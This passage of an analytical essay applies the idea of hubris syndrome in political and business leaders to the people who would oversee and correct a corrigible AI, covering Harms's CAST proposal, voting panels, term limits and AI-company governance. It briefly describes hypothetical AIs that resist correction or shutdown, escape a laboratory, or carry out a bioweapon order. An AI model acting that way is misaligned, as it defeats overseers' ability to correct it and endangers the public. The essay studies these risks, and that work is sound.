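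Mentoring has the same weakness. Owen wants mentors for executives who show early signs of hubris, but he also quotes the management scholar Manfred Kets de Vries, who thinks that truly hubristic people ignore every opportunity to get advice. If both are right, mentoring has to begin before the executive seems to need it.

A board is a stronger check because it can act without the executive's permission. Independent directors can refuse an acquisition or dismiss the person who proposed it, and research on acquisition premiums suggests that vigilant boards restrain confident executives. But directors often fail to use their powers. Owen thinks that Fred Goodwin's success in taking over NatWest encouraged both him and his chairman at the Royal Bank of Scotland to buy the Dutch bank ABN Amro, a deal that helped to ruin them. The chairman should have restrained Goodwin, but he had shared in the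 earlier success. At HBOS, another British bank, the head of corporate lending kept lending well into the financial crisis, and Owen thinks the chairman and chief executive failed to rein him in.

John Browne's exit from BP is hardly a success for boards either. He resigned in 2007 after a judge publicly criticised him for lying to a court about his private life. The court case was not about how he ran the company.

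Directors could start with a milder step than dismissal. *Why it's so hard for CEOs to stay grounded* (Nohria, 2026) describes a new chief executive who came to a workshop at Harvard Business School, apologised profusely for being a few minutes late and threw away his own coffee cup. Five years later he returned in a chauffeured car with a bodyguard and a chief of staff, late again, and did not apologise. His staff had asked for a hotel suite and his favourite organic wine. Nohria stresses that the man was never rude, so this is not hubris syndrome, but it is a rare case in which one observer saw the same person at both stages.

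Nohria thinks perks and deference are largely responsible for the change. Each perk solves a real problem, such as security or lack of time, and the executive gradually stops noticing it. His colleague Rakesh Khurana calls the result "structurally induced narcissism". A board can cut perks without deciding whether anyone's personality has changed, but it can't do much about flattery.

Owen also mentions an "Anti-Hubris Toolkit" for companies, with tools to strengthen the board, pick up faint warning signals and make the chief executive less isolated. In 2016 he called them tentative first steps.

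### Ministers who object

A Cabinet resembles a board, but the prime minister it is supposed to restrain appoints its members and can dismiss them one at a time. Even if most of them privately think a policy is mad, the first to say so takes the risk alone. A leader who replaces a few critics every year also ends up with a Cabinet of people who have never successfully disagreed with the leader. Geoffrey Howe was the last remaining member of Thatcher's 1979 Cabinet when he resigned in November 1990.

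The fall of Lloyd George in October 1922 shows that a leader's appointees can be less willing to remove him than people he did not appoint. Most of the leading Conservatives in his Cabinet wanted to stay in the coalition, but Conservative MPs, whom he had not appointed, voted by about two to one to leave it. Bonar Law came back to speak against the coalition, and did more to stop Lloyd George from outside the government than he had recently been able to do as his friend.

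A minister who can't change the leader's mind can resign, which signals to the party and the public that something is wrong. This occasionally works. Howe's resignation speech prompted Heseltine to challenge Thatcher for the leadership, and she left office about two weeks later. More often, the leader carries on. Eden's resignation in February 1938 did not stop Chamberlain from seeking an agreement with the dictators, and Robin Cook's resignation from Blair's Cabinet three days before the invasion of Iraq did not prevent it. When a resignation fails, it also leaves the Cabinet with one fewer critic, which makes the next bad decision a little easier.

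### Removal and term limits

Voters did not remove any of the five leaders whom Owen and Davidson judged to be definite cases. They re-elected Blair twice and Bush once after the dates given for the onset of the syndrome. This is not very surprising, since voters can't see how a leader treats colleagues, and confidence appeals to them in a campaign.

Impeachment is even less suitable. The House of Representatives has impeached three American presidents, but the Senate has convicted none of them, because conviction takes a two-thirds majority. Impeachment is also meant for serious misconduct, which does not include contempt for advisers. The threat of it can work when there is clear evidence of a crime, as it did in 1974, when Nixon resigned.

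Party revolt has a better record. It removed the prime minister in all four British cases, but only after some years. The table shows roughly how long each leader stayed in office after the proposed onset, and how much of that time a term limit would have cut.

| Leader | What ended their time in office | Years in office after onset | Cut by an eight-year limit | Cut by a four-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
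| David Lloyd George | Conservative MPs left his coalition | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neville Chamberlain | About 40 of his own side voted against him | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Margaret Thatcher | Leadership challenge | 2½ | 2½ | 2½ |
| Tony Blair | Pressure from his own MPs | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| George W. Bush | Two-term limit | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **22½** | **4½** | **14½** |

An eight-year limit would have prevented only one of the five onsets of hubris syndrome, Thatcher's, because she would have left in May 1987, a month before her third election victory. It would have cut the total time in office after onset by a fifth. Bush already had such a limit, and the invasion of Iraq came in his third year in office and Blair's sixth. A four-year limit would have cut that total time by nearly two-thirds, but it would still have prevented only Thatcher's onset, and few countries would want to change their leader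 so often.

Selten nevertheless wants the international community to ban anyone from holding power for more than eight years. He thinks the United States was right to let a president be re-elected only once, and that other countries should follow. The great advantage of his proposal is that it applies to every leader, hubristic or not, so nobody has to make a diagnosis that the leader could dispute. It also protects a country from a ruler who has merely gone stale.

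One objection to a two-term limit is that the evidence for a sharp rise in risk after eight years is thin, since some leaders developed the syndrome sooner. The limit also removes good leaders. It would have forced Roosevelt out in January 1941, eleven months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Another objection is that the limit weakens elections as a constraint, because a leader in a final term no longer has to please voters.

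Enforcement is the most serious problem. Selten does not say who would remove a president who ignored the ban, and the rulers who most need a limit are the best placed to get rid of it. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, while Xi Jinping held the post. In 2008 Vladimir Putin complied with Russia's limit on consecutive terms by becoming prime minister, then returned to the presidency four years later. A worldwide ban might still help slightly by giving domestic opponents a standard to appeal to, though it would probably work best in countries that could already remove their leaders.

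### Whether the change fades after office

Removing a leader from power protects the public whether or not the leader recovers. Whether the leader recovers is still a test of Owen and Davidson's theory, and it matters in practice if the leader might return to power.

Owen and Davidson admit that remission is hard to prove, and their five cases show why. Chamberlain served loyally under Churchill but died of cancer six months after he stopped being prime minister. The only evidence on Bush and Blair is Owen's conflicting impressions. Thatcher told her supporters that she would be a very good back-seat driver and spent years attacking Major's policy on Europe. That might be persistent hubris, or sincere disagreement from someone with free time to express it.

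Lloyd George lived for more than 22 years after he left office, and the evidence is mixed on whether the change in him reversed. In the late 1920s he worked patiently with John Maynard Keynes and other economists on a detailed plan to reduce unemployment, which does not suggest contempt for advice. But in 1936 he visited Hitler and came home praising him highly.

A retired leader would score lower on the checklist without having changed, because several of the symptoms require power. Leaders also tend to lose power because something has gone badly wrong, and failure might humble them even if they kept their jobs. To separate the effect of losing power from the effect of failure, researchers could compare popular leaders who left because of term limits with leaders whose parties forced them out. Subordinates in a leader's next job, such as the staff of a foundation, could report whether the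 old behaviour continued.

Owen now writes only that the syndrome "may well abate". But in *Too proud to lead*, Laker, Cobb and Trehan (2021) argue that such changes are almost always permanent. They describe a study of 411 leaders in 160 organisations that looked at some people's actions up to three years after they left, which is the right kind of follow-up. However, they base their claim of permanence on the ICD-10 precedent of personality change after suffering. This is circular, because ICD-10 defined such changes as enduring, so people who recovered quickly never qualified. Until somebody publishes better evidence, it would be prudent not to give a former leader power again on the assumption that a few years without it have cured them.

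### Treatment and training

As of 2026, nobody appears to have tested a treatment for hubris syndrome. Recruiting patients would be hard, since people who are certain that history will vindicate them are unlikely to ask for help. *The Leadership Hubris Epidemic*, a collection edited by Garrard (2017), therefore emphasises prevention over cure.

The closest thing to a trial of prevention in government took place in Pakistan. In *Altruism in Governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned 213 new civil servants to four kinds of training. The recruits, called "junior deputy ministers", had just passed a competitive examination. One group was taught that empathy helps people's careers and organisations, another that anyone can become more empathetic, and a third both. The fourth was taught some macroeconomics. Each course began with a 15-minute recorded lecture, followed two weeks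 later by a two-hour online session.

Two months after the training, a blood bank asked the recruits to donate. The first group made about twice as many donations as the macroeconomics group, but only when the request was for the recruit's exact blood type. The first group also chose more often to visit an orphanage and got better marks for teamwork. *Training Effective Altruism* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a year later trained officials were 50% to 100% more likely to choose social policies.

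These results are impressive for so little teaching, perhaps suspiciously so. The group that heard both messages did not improve, even though one of the messages worked on its own. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that people help others partly to show that they are good, and that a good deed is weaker evidence of this if anyone's character can change. They may be right, but with only about 53 people in each group, the result could also be due to chance. The successful message is also poorly suited to a prime minister, who cannot earn a further promotion by being considerate.

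Rutgers Business School's *Simple actions may help executives conjure up humility* describes a smaller intervention, tested over ten days on 97 leaders and 194 of their followers. Every morning the researchers randomly assigned each leader to write about a loved one, an acquaintance or a treasured object. In the evening, followers rated how humbly the leader had behaved. The researchers concluded that thinking about a loved one made leaders feel more secure and act more humbly, and they suggest keeping family photographs at work. Many arrogant executives already do this, so photographs may not be enough, and the effect the researchers measured lasted a day.

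A proper trial would start with people who are about to gain power and follow them for years. The workshop where Nohria met his chief executive would be a good place to run one, because it recruits executives as they take up their posts and invites them back later. Researchers could offer an outside mentor to a randomly chosen half of the executives and have subordinates rate every executive anonymously each year.

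## Forecasting the change in a person who alone can correct an advanced AI

Nobody has yet had sole authority to correct an advanced AI, so these remedies haven't been tried on anyone in that position. Max Harms, Potham's co-author and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has described the kind of AI that would create such a position.

### An AI whose only goal is to be corrigible

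Harms set out his plan in *CAST* ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), a 2024 series of essays. Most developers try to give an AI good values. Harms thinks they will probably fail, because human values are complicated and training is imprecise, and that an AI with slightly wrong values will resist correction. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave the example of an AI that learns in training to seek a thumbs-up from people. Once it has real power, it may keep pursuing thumbs-ups for their own sake even when people tell it to stop. An AI that was slightly wrong about corrigibility should be easier to repair, because it would still mostly want its overseers to be able to repair it.

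Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal because any second goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction. An AI that was 99% corrigible and cared 1% about making paperclips might still see some advantage in escaping the laboratory to make them. When Wiblin asked how anyone could know which goal would prevail, Harms answered that they couldn't.

Such an AI has no morals of its own. If a member of the public asks it to design a biological weapon, it refuses only because its overseer has told it to refuse such requests. Harms thinks that if the overseer asks, the AI should check repeatedly that the overseer understands the consequences, and then build the weapon. He thinks misuse is probably the plan's greatest flaw, and insists in *CAST* that a superintelligent AI must only ever be corrigible to "wise representatives".

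Harms thinks the people who can correct the AI need wisdom, a deep love of humanity and the strength to resist corruption even with ultimate power. If nobody like that exists, he thinks developers should abandon the plan. He likes to imagine five people whom governments have chosen for being wise, benevolent and stable. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that he didn't trust governments to find five such people and wasn't sure he could either. Harms doesn't trust governments to do it, but he thought he would have a good chance himself if he had a year, plenty of money and nobody pressuring him. Among other things, he would look for old people who had been under intense pressure and had thrived without changing deeply.

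This is sensible to look for, but it would not have excluded everyone in Owen and Davidson's study. Lloyd George had spent eleven years in the Cabinet, and Chamberlain more than five as Chancellor, before they became prime minister and, in Owen and Davidson's judgement, changed. Coping well with pressure under a boss is weak evidence of how someone will behave without one. Dai raised a similar difficulty when he asked how anyone could know whether a group was really benevolent or only behaved that way while its members had little power.

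Harms would much rather the world stopped trying to build superintelligent AI for now. He told Wiblin that his plan was "extremely dangerous". At the time, no company was pursuing it and there had been essentially no experiments. A month later he published a list of serious flaws in the plan, including that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had failed. These are mostly doubts about whether anyone can build such an AI. If someone can, the overseer's character becomes the main concern.

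### No wiser than its overseer

The blogger Peter McCluskey defends the plan in *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* (2026). He expects a corrigible AI to learn what its overseer wants so well that it eventually needs few instructions. He mostly sets aside the risk of an AI that obeys the wrong people, and he thinks most critics of corrigibility are really worried that people aren't fit to control such an AI.

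A commenter on McCluskey's essay objected that an AI only its overseer can correct would behave no more wisely or morally than that overseer. The commenter added that 2–4% of overseers would be sociopaths, with perhaps a higher share among technology magnates and authoritarian rulers, but thought things would probably go well with one cautious, wise and saintly overseer, provided that power doesn't corrupt. A defender of the plan replied that it was meant only for a trustworthy overseer and that, if it works, what remains is "a very difficult but ordinary human challenge".

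The proviso about power is more worrying than the critic's figure for sociopaths. A sociopath has usually harmed colleagues in the past, and a careful selection panel might discover this. The panel would find no such history for someone who changes only after being chosen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, suggested in October 2008 why power might corrupt even sincere people. He supposed that humans evolved to believe honestly that they would rule better than the current rulers, and then, once in power, to use it for themselves and their families. A young revolutionary who promised to govern for everyone would mean it and wouldn't foresee the change. His follow-up essay, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that people run on "corrupted hardware" and so should obey a rule against cheating to seize power, even when cheating seems certain to do good. He thought an AI would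 not have this tendency by itself, because the tendency is a biological adaptation.

The evolutionary explanation is hard to test. It also suggests that most people would change, whereas Owen and Davidson found the syndrome in a minority. But if Yudkowsky is right about the difference between people and AIs, Harms's plan puts an AI that power would not corrupt under the control of a person it might corrupt.

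Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first released in 2014, considers the greatest risks of AI political rather than technical. Harms, by contrast, thinks that a mistake in building the AI is a far greater danger than misuse. Hibbard shows what it would mean for an AI to serve only some people by writing the value it gives an outcome as a weighted sum:

U = Σ c(d) × u(d)

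Here u(d) is how much person d values the outcome, c(d) is the weight the AI gives that person, and the weights add up to 1. In the most unequal case, one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. A corrigible AI follows instructions rather than adding up values, but if only one person can correct it, the effect is much the same, because nobody else's objection counts.

Hibbard warned that a single system with absolute power over humanity would be a great temptation, quoting Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Some of his evidence is poor. He describes Hogeveen and colleagues' experiment on motor resonance as a finding about people with higher social positions, but its participants had only written about having power.

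His point about soldiers is much stronger. He observed that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. This is probably the best answer to the claim that what remains is an ordinary human problem. Finding trustworthy rulers is an old problem, but societies have survived bad ones partly because every ruler needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse. Nixon's defence secretary could tell the military chiefs to check with him before they obeyed the president, but he would have had no one to tell if a corrigible AI had been doing the work of the chiefs and their troops.

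### The conditions for the syndrome

Owen and Davidson link hubris syndrome to overwhelming success, years in power and very little constraint. Most of the changes they identified also came during or just after a crisis.

Whether an overseer starts out with overwhelming success depends on how they got the job. A founder whose company won the race to build the most capable AI would have it, and an official whom a committee chose for being careful might not. Either could take credit for what the AI achieved. If it finds a cure for a disease, the overseer can truthfully say it did so on their orders. Billett and Qian think chief executives mistake luck for skill in much the same way, and an overseer would have many more successes to misread.

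The design does not limit how many years an overseer serves. Harms hopes that a few key inventions or actions would end the period of greatest danger, so an overseer who then stepped down might not serve for long. But four of the five leaders changed within about two years of taking office. It is also unclear whether time in office itself causes the change. If repeated success causes it, an overseer could quickly reach the equivalent of Thatcher's ninth year, because a fast AI could produce a decade's worth of decisions and victories in one year. If the cause is living for years among people who defer to the leader, the AI's speed would make little difference.

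Crisis fits the overseer's position best, because the purpose of Harms's plan is to get through an emergency. Rival overseers could make the emergency worse. The critic of McCluskey's essay expects a winner-take-all contest between groups with corrigible AIs, with each AI pursuing its side's goals at least as aggressively as its overseer would. McCluskey hopes the AIs would seek a worldwide agreement to slow down, but accepts that decisions too urgent for consultation would be a real problem. Harms sees perhaps a 25% chance that an AI would have to work too fast, or on matters too complex, for a team of wise operators to verify what it does. An overseer in that position would have a plausible excuse for consulting nobody and good reason to feel indispensable.

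How far others can still constrain the overseer depends on what the AI can do. At present a court could jail the founder of an AI company even if the company's AI ignored the court. That would change if the AI could supply its overseer with money, persuasion and armed force. Each improvement in the AI would then weaken the constraint, even if the overseer did nothing. By contrast, Blair needed years to weaken Cabinet government, according to Skidelsky's reading of Owen.

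### What each symptom would do to correction

A corrigible AI gives its overseer warnings, explanations and a working off switch, but the overseer has to use them. The table lists Owen and Davidson's fourteen symptoms in order, with how each might affect the overseer's correction of the AI. These effects are inferences, since there has been no such overseer to observe.

| | Symptom | Likely effect on correction |
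|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeks power and glory | Sets the AI to work on increasing the overseer's own power |
| 2 | Acts to look good | Prefers impressive projects to dull safety work |
| 3 | Cares too much about image | Conceals the AI's faults, because repairing them would mean admitting them |
| 4 | Talks in a messianic way | Treats a pause for testing as a betrayal of the mission |
| 5 | Identifies with the nation or organisation | Tells the AI to serve humanity, and means the overseer's own interests |
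| 6 | Uses the third person or royal "we" | Has little direct effect, though staff may notice it |
| 7 | Despises advice | Dismisses warnings from the AI and from staff |
| 8 | Believes they can achieve almost anything | Gives the AI new powers faster than anyone can check how it uses them |
| 9 | Feels answerable only to history or God | Refuses audits |
| 10 | Is certain of vindication | Regards early harm as the price of later success |
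| 11 | Loses contact with reality | Retrains the AI because its reports are accurate but unwelcome |
| 12 | Is restless and reckless | Approves irreversible steps without waiting for the analysis |
| 13 | Is morally certain | Stops asking the AI what a plan will cost |
| 14 | Neglects detail | Skips inspections |

Contempt for advice would defeat the AI's habit of checking before it obeys. Repeated checks help an overseer who has misunderstood something, but one who understands the warning and despises it will confirm the order again. Another commenter on McCluskey's essay distinguishes an AI that does what its overseer says, one that does what the overseer means, and an ideal one that does what the overseer really wants. Harms's AI does what the overseer means. Because hubris changes what the overseer intends, this AI would catch a slip of the tongue in a hubristic order but still carry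 out the intention behind it.

McCluskey expects overseers to become less likely to act foolishly against the AI's advice, because they will see more and more evidence that the advice is good. He worries a little about the opposite danger, an overseer who habitually approves whatever the AI proposes. His optimism is reasonable for most people, but the leaders Owen and Davidson describe stopped listening to good advisers.

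An overseer's neglect of detail could be as dangerous as contempt, because the first corrigible AIs will probably be only partly corrigible. Harms wants developers to spend a long time finding and repairing the AIs' flaws, and his hope that a nearly corrigible AI will become fully corrigible depends on an overseer who wants to repair it. His main guess is that the plan would fail because people see the AI behave well in the laboratory, assume the work is finished and release it too soon. A hubristic overseer would be especially likely to make that mistake. Harms discusses misuse and mistakes as separate dangers, but hubris syndrome in an overseer could increase both.

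Overseers could make reversible choices permanent because they believe history will vindicate them. Potham and Harms want the AI to ask for guidance before an irreversible step, which helps only if the overseer gives a sensible answer. An overseer who expects future generations to be grateful has a reason to approve the step, since a lesser successor might otherwise undo the work. Thatcher's successors replaced the poll tax in 1993, less than three years after she left office. A sole overseer could order the AI to ignore all later overseers and keep its present goals permanently. An AI that accepts any change of goals would warn against this one and then accept it, after which it would no longer be corrigible. Hibbard wrote that people can correct bad political decisions but probably could not correct a bad decision in the development of AI.

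Designers might try to make the AI loyal to the overseer as they were when appointed. Harms has considered an AI with the opposite fault, which treats a wiser, future version of the person in front of it as its real overseer. He expects it would at first resist when the actual person tried to switch it off. An AI loyal to a past version would presumably do the same, so the designers would have guarded against the overseer's hubris by giving up the corrigibility they wanted.

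### Hidden errors and permanent power

A competent AI may hide an overseer's errors by filling in what the overseer missed. When an elected leader neglects the details of a policy, it usually fails in public, which opponents can use against the leader. But if an overseer in their ninth year gives a careless order to reorganise a country's hospital supplies, the AI could work out the missing details and get the supplies delivered on time. The staff would see another success, and the overseer would learn that care is unnecessary.

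Even the hubristic chief executives whom Aktas and his colleagues studied adjusted their bids after investors reacted to earlier deals. The overseer of an AI that carries out orders skilfully might get no such lesson until they gave an order whose purpose was wrong, and the AI's skill would then make the harm worse. An outside assessor would be misled too, because the fourteenth symptom of hubris syndrome, hubristic incompetence, shows only when things visibly go wrong.

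Potham and Harms call for transparency logs and audits, which could show how much the AI had to fix. These would help if somebody other than the overseer read them. An error the AI repairs does no harm, so a hubristic overseer with a capable AI might do less damage in an ordinary year than a hubristic prime minister, but the remaining damage could come all at once.

Owen expects the syndrome to fade once a leader loses power. The evidence for this is thin, but losing office at least stopped the five leaders from using its powers to do more harm. They had stayed in office for an average of four and a half years after the proposed onset. An overseer whom nobody could remove might stay for decades and, if Owen is right that recovery depends on losing power, would not recover in that time.

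### Five overseers in succession

Suppose that each overseer does hand over to another, and that each has the same chance of developing the syndrome as the leaders in Owen and Davidson's study, 5 in 44 or about 11%. Each then has a 39 in 44 chance of avoiding it. The chance of at least one case among five successive sole overseers is:

1 − (39/44)⁵ ≈ 0.45

So there is a 45% chance that at least one of the five would change. But the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, and the chance could therefore be much lower or higher than 45%.

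| Chance for each overseer | At least one case in two overseers | In five | In ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 11% (5 in 44) | 21% | 45% | 70% |
| 24% | 42% | 75% | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the five overseers would change independently of one another. That is probably not quite true, because they would hold the same post, use much the same AI and perhaps owe their appointment to the same people. If either all five changed or none did, the chance that at least one changed would be only 11%. If no two could both change, that chance would be 57%. Their shared circumstances would probably bring the figure below 45%, but would also make it more likely that several overseers changed.

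A hubristic overseer might also abolish the rules that restrained them or choose an admirer as successor. Either would make later cases more likely, but it would not change the 45% estimate, which only concerns whether a first case ever occurs.

The result also depends on how long each overseer serves. Leaders in the study held office for an average of about four and a half years, so five overseers like them would cover roughly 23 years. At the 2.5% yearly rate implied by the study, a single overseer who served all 23 years would have about a 44% chance of changing. If the yearly risk is constant, replacing overseers therefore does little to prevent a first case, but it stops one case from lasting decades.

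Developing the syndrome does not necessarily lead to disaster. Chamberlain, one of Owen and Davidson's five cases, reversed his policy towards Hitler within weeks of the occupation of Prague. The 45% is the chance that at least one overseer would develop the syndrome, and nobody has a comparable figure for how often a hubristic overseer would do something irreversible.

### Reasons to doubt the forecast

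The base rate comes from elected leaders and could be too low or too high for a sole overseer. Elected leaders faced parties, courts and voters, so a person without those constraints may be at greater risk. But these leaders had also spent much of their lives competing for power, and people who do that may be unusually prone to hubris. If a panel deliberately chose a cautious person with little ambition, the risk might be lower. Nobody knows which difference matters more, and the evidence that power itself causes the change is weak.

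Owen wrote in HuffPost that politicians are not the only people who develop hubris, and he pointed to the bankers of the 2008 crash. His examples make it more reasonable to apply the idea to the head of an AI company. They give less support for applying it to an engineer, because the bankers he named ran large organisations or held senior posts in them.

A narrow technical role may not feel like ruling. An overseer might spend three mornings a week reading test results and approving small changes, with no crowds or ministers, and be unknown to most people. A missile officer has enormous destructive power at hand, but the job consists of following a procedure, and it would be surprising if it made people messianic. An overseer who could only switch the AI off would be in a similar position. The overseer in Harms's plan also tells the AI what to do, which is much closer to governing. And on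 Selten's definition, overwhelming success can bring on the change even without great power, so an obscure overseer might still change if their AI was transforming medicine.

Developers may also never build an AI that is purely corrigible. A reviewer who greatly admires *CAST* still worries that it would concentrate power too much. The reviewer thinks a written constitution might produce a better world if there are several powerful AIs and alignment turns out not to be very hard. Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. According to the critic who commented on McCluskey's essay, it describes both pure obedience and pure reliance on the AI's own ethics as dangerous, and is meant as a compromise between them.

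Harms would object that an AI with some ethics of its own might resist a correction it needed. But such an AI might also refuse a hubristic overseer's worst orders. The overseer would have to retrain it before it obeyed, which would take time and probably the help of other people, some of whom might refuse.

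## Deciding who may correct an AI, and for how long

If only one person can correct an AI, nobody else has a formal way to say no. Developers can change that by setting rules for who may give the AI orders. Each rule protects against some symptoms of hubris syndrome, but also makes the AI slower to command, harder to keep secret or less clear about whom to obey. AI companies already have arrangements that are relevant to these choices, though nobody designed them to test hubris syndrome.

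### Sharing the authority among five people

Suppose five overseers share the authority, as Harms imagines, and every order needs three votes. A member who despises advice and thinks he can achieve almost anything would still have to persuade two colleagues. If each member has the 5 in 44 chance of changing that Owen and Davidson's count implies, and they change independently, the chance that exactly k of them are affected is:

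P(k) = C(5,k) × (5/44)ᵏ × (39/44)⁵⁻ᵏ

Nobody is affected in 55% of panels, one member is in 35% and two are in 9%. A majority is affected in about 1.2% of panels, roughly a ninth of the risk that a single overseer is affected. But 45% of panels contain at least one affected member, who could block every correction if the rules required unanimity.

| Votes needed for an order | Chance that affected members could block it | Chance that affected members could pass it alone |
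|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 45% | Under 0.01% |

A five-member panel can use different thresholds for different orders. Any two members might be able to switch the AI off, while giving it new powers or making its goals permanent might take four votes. Members whom power had changed would then need to number at least four to keep the AI running against their colleagues' wishes or to take an irreversible step on their own. The drawback is that two frightened, bribed or mistaken members could shut down a system that hospitals depend on.

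Requiring more than one person to agree to an irreversible act has a precedent. In the usual account, which some historians dispute, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing him during the Cuban missile crisis. He needed two other officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

The United States, by contrast, lets its president order a nuclear strike alone, because a warning might leave only minutes to respond. A panel overseeing an AI would face the same pressure and might let one duty member handle emergencies. That would restore sole authority in a crisis, which is when most of the changes that Owen and Davidson identified began. Letting the duty member only pause the AI would be safer, though a pause could be disastrous if a rival's AI kept running.

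Five people are also more likely than one to leak a secret. If the panel splits, or two members contradict each other, the AI needs a rule for deciding whose instructions to follow.

### When the members change together

The 1.2% is probably too low, because it is right only if one member's change makes no difference to the others, and five people who run the same AI will share its successes. It is also uncertain because the sample behind it is small. If the true rate for each member were 5%, a majority would be affected in 0.1% of panels, and if it were 24%, in 9%.

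Suppose that one panel in ten has a triumph that raises each member's chance of changing to 60%, while in the other nine panels the chance is 6%. The average member's risk is still about 11%. But a majority would be affected in 7% of panels, nearly six times as many as when members change independently. The share of panels with at least one affected member would fall from 45% to 34%. Shared success therefore weakens majority voting the most, though that rule looks best when members are independent.

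A dominant member can do even more harm. If two colleagues always vote with him, a change in him alone is enough to capture the panel, even if both colleagues are healthy, and the risk returns to about 11%. Group loyalty has a similar effect when members notice that a colleague has changed but protect him, perhaps because he appointed them or because exposing him would discredit work they did together. Owen describes something similar in his account of Fred Goodwin and his chairman at the Royal Bank of Scotland.

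Members would find it easier to vote against a dominant colleague if ballots were secret, or if they wrote down their views before discussing an order. Both measures take time, and secret ballots also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

### Choosing and removing overseers

The panel's members are less likely to defer to the same person if different bodies choose them. A court, a legislature, the company's staff and a scientific academy might each fill a seat. This would be slow, and the members might quarrel, but a panel whose members choose their own successors could easily fill up with admirers of its strongest member.

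Removal deals with overseers who feel answerable only to history or God. It works only if the AI stops accepting the dismissed person's orders. No overseer must be able to change the list of authorised overseers through the AI, or one facing dismissal could order it to ignore the dismissal. Whoever keeps the list then has great power too, and during a disputed dismissal two people might both claim to be in charge. It would help if, until the dispute was over, the AI accepted only orders to pause.

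The closest equivalent in today's AI companies is the power to dismiss a chief executive. Anthropic divides that power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public sale of shares, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders, among them the chief executive, Dario Amodei, will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

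The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But the board of an American company normally appoints and dismisses its chief executive, so the trust could probably remove Amodei indirectly by electing directors willing to dismiss him. According to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats in early October but had left one of them empty. The chief executive normally breaks ties, except where he has a conflict of interest, as he presumably would over his own dismissal. Even if he could not break a tie, the trust's three directors would have needed a fourth vote out of six to dismiss him.

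The founders have another protection. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. According to Popular AI, if most of the remaining founders can't agree how to vote, their votes will generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. A chief executive who lost the other founders' support would therefore be much weaker. But these founders have shared all his successes, so they are among the people most likely to change with him or excuse him.

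The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote, and loops thought it should.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The dispute was about candour, not hubris, but a formal power to dismiss a leader is of little use if the staff would leave with him. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and replace the company's directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace any directors who tried to dismiss him.

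A corrigible AI might make it easier to remove an overseer, because it would have no personal loyalty to that person and would not threaten to resign. That advantage depends entirely on who controls the list of people allowed to correct the AI.

### How long they serve

Fixed terms guard against an overseer who comes to identify the project with himself and thinks nobody else can finish it, mainly by limiting how long such a person stays in charge.

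An overseer who becomes hubristic during a four-year term does so, on average, about halfway through, with two years left. Owen and Davidson's count implies a yearly rate of 2.5%, so an affected person would hold a given seat roughly 2.5% × 2 = 5% of the time. The table extends this to a panel of five, assuming that members change independently and stay hubristic until they leave.

| Length of each term | Share of the time that a seat has an affected overseer | Chance that a majority is affected at any moment |
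|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| 4 years | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 12% | 1.3% |
| 20 years | 22% | 7% |

Shorter terms would help even more if the risk rises with time in office, as Selten believes. If the risk depends instead on the number of successes, a fast AI might produce so many that terms could last only months.

Very short terms have their own dangers. An overseer who spends the first year learning how the AI works may approve whatever it proposes, then leave just as they become useful. Short terms also make it harder to keep the means of controlling the AI secret, because more people learn them. Over 20 years, a five-seat panel with four-year terms would have 25 members, compared with five if each served the whole period. Staggering the terms would at least keep some experienced members on the panel.

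A term limit is hardest to enforce in an emergency, when an experienced overseer seems most necessary, as Franklin Roosevelt did in wartime. Banning all extensions would sometimes remove the best person available, but if extensions were allowed in a crisis, the limit would probably fail to remove the overseers it was meant for.

### Who watches them

A panel can't remove a member for developing hubris syndrome unless somebody notices the change. An outside reviewer could look for growing isolation, neglect of detail and contempt for warnings. For example, records might show that an overseer overrode two of the AI's 40 warnings in the first year and 30 of 40 in the fourth. The overseer might have been right each time, but somebody should check whether the overrides were justified. The reviewer would need access to secret material and to the staff. Urgent orders might have to go ahead before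 the review.

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them to study their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or would help criminals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls within them.

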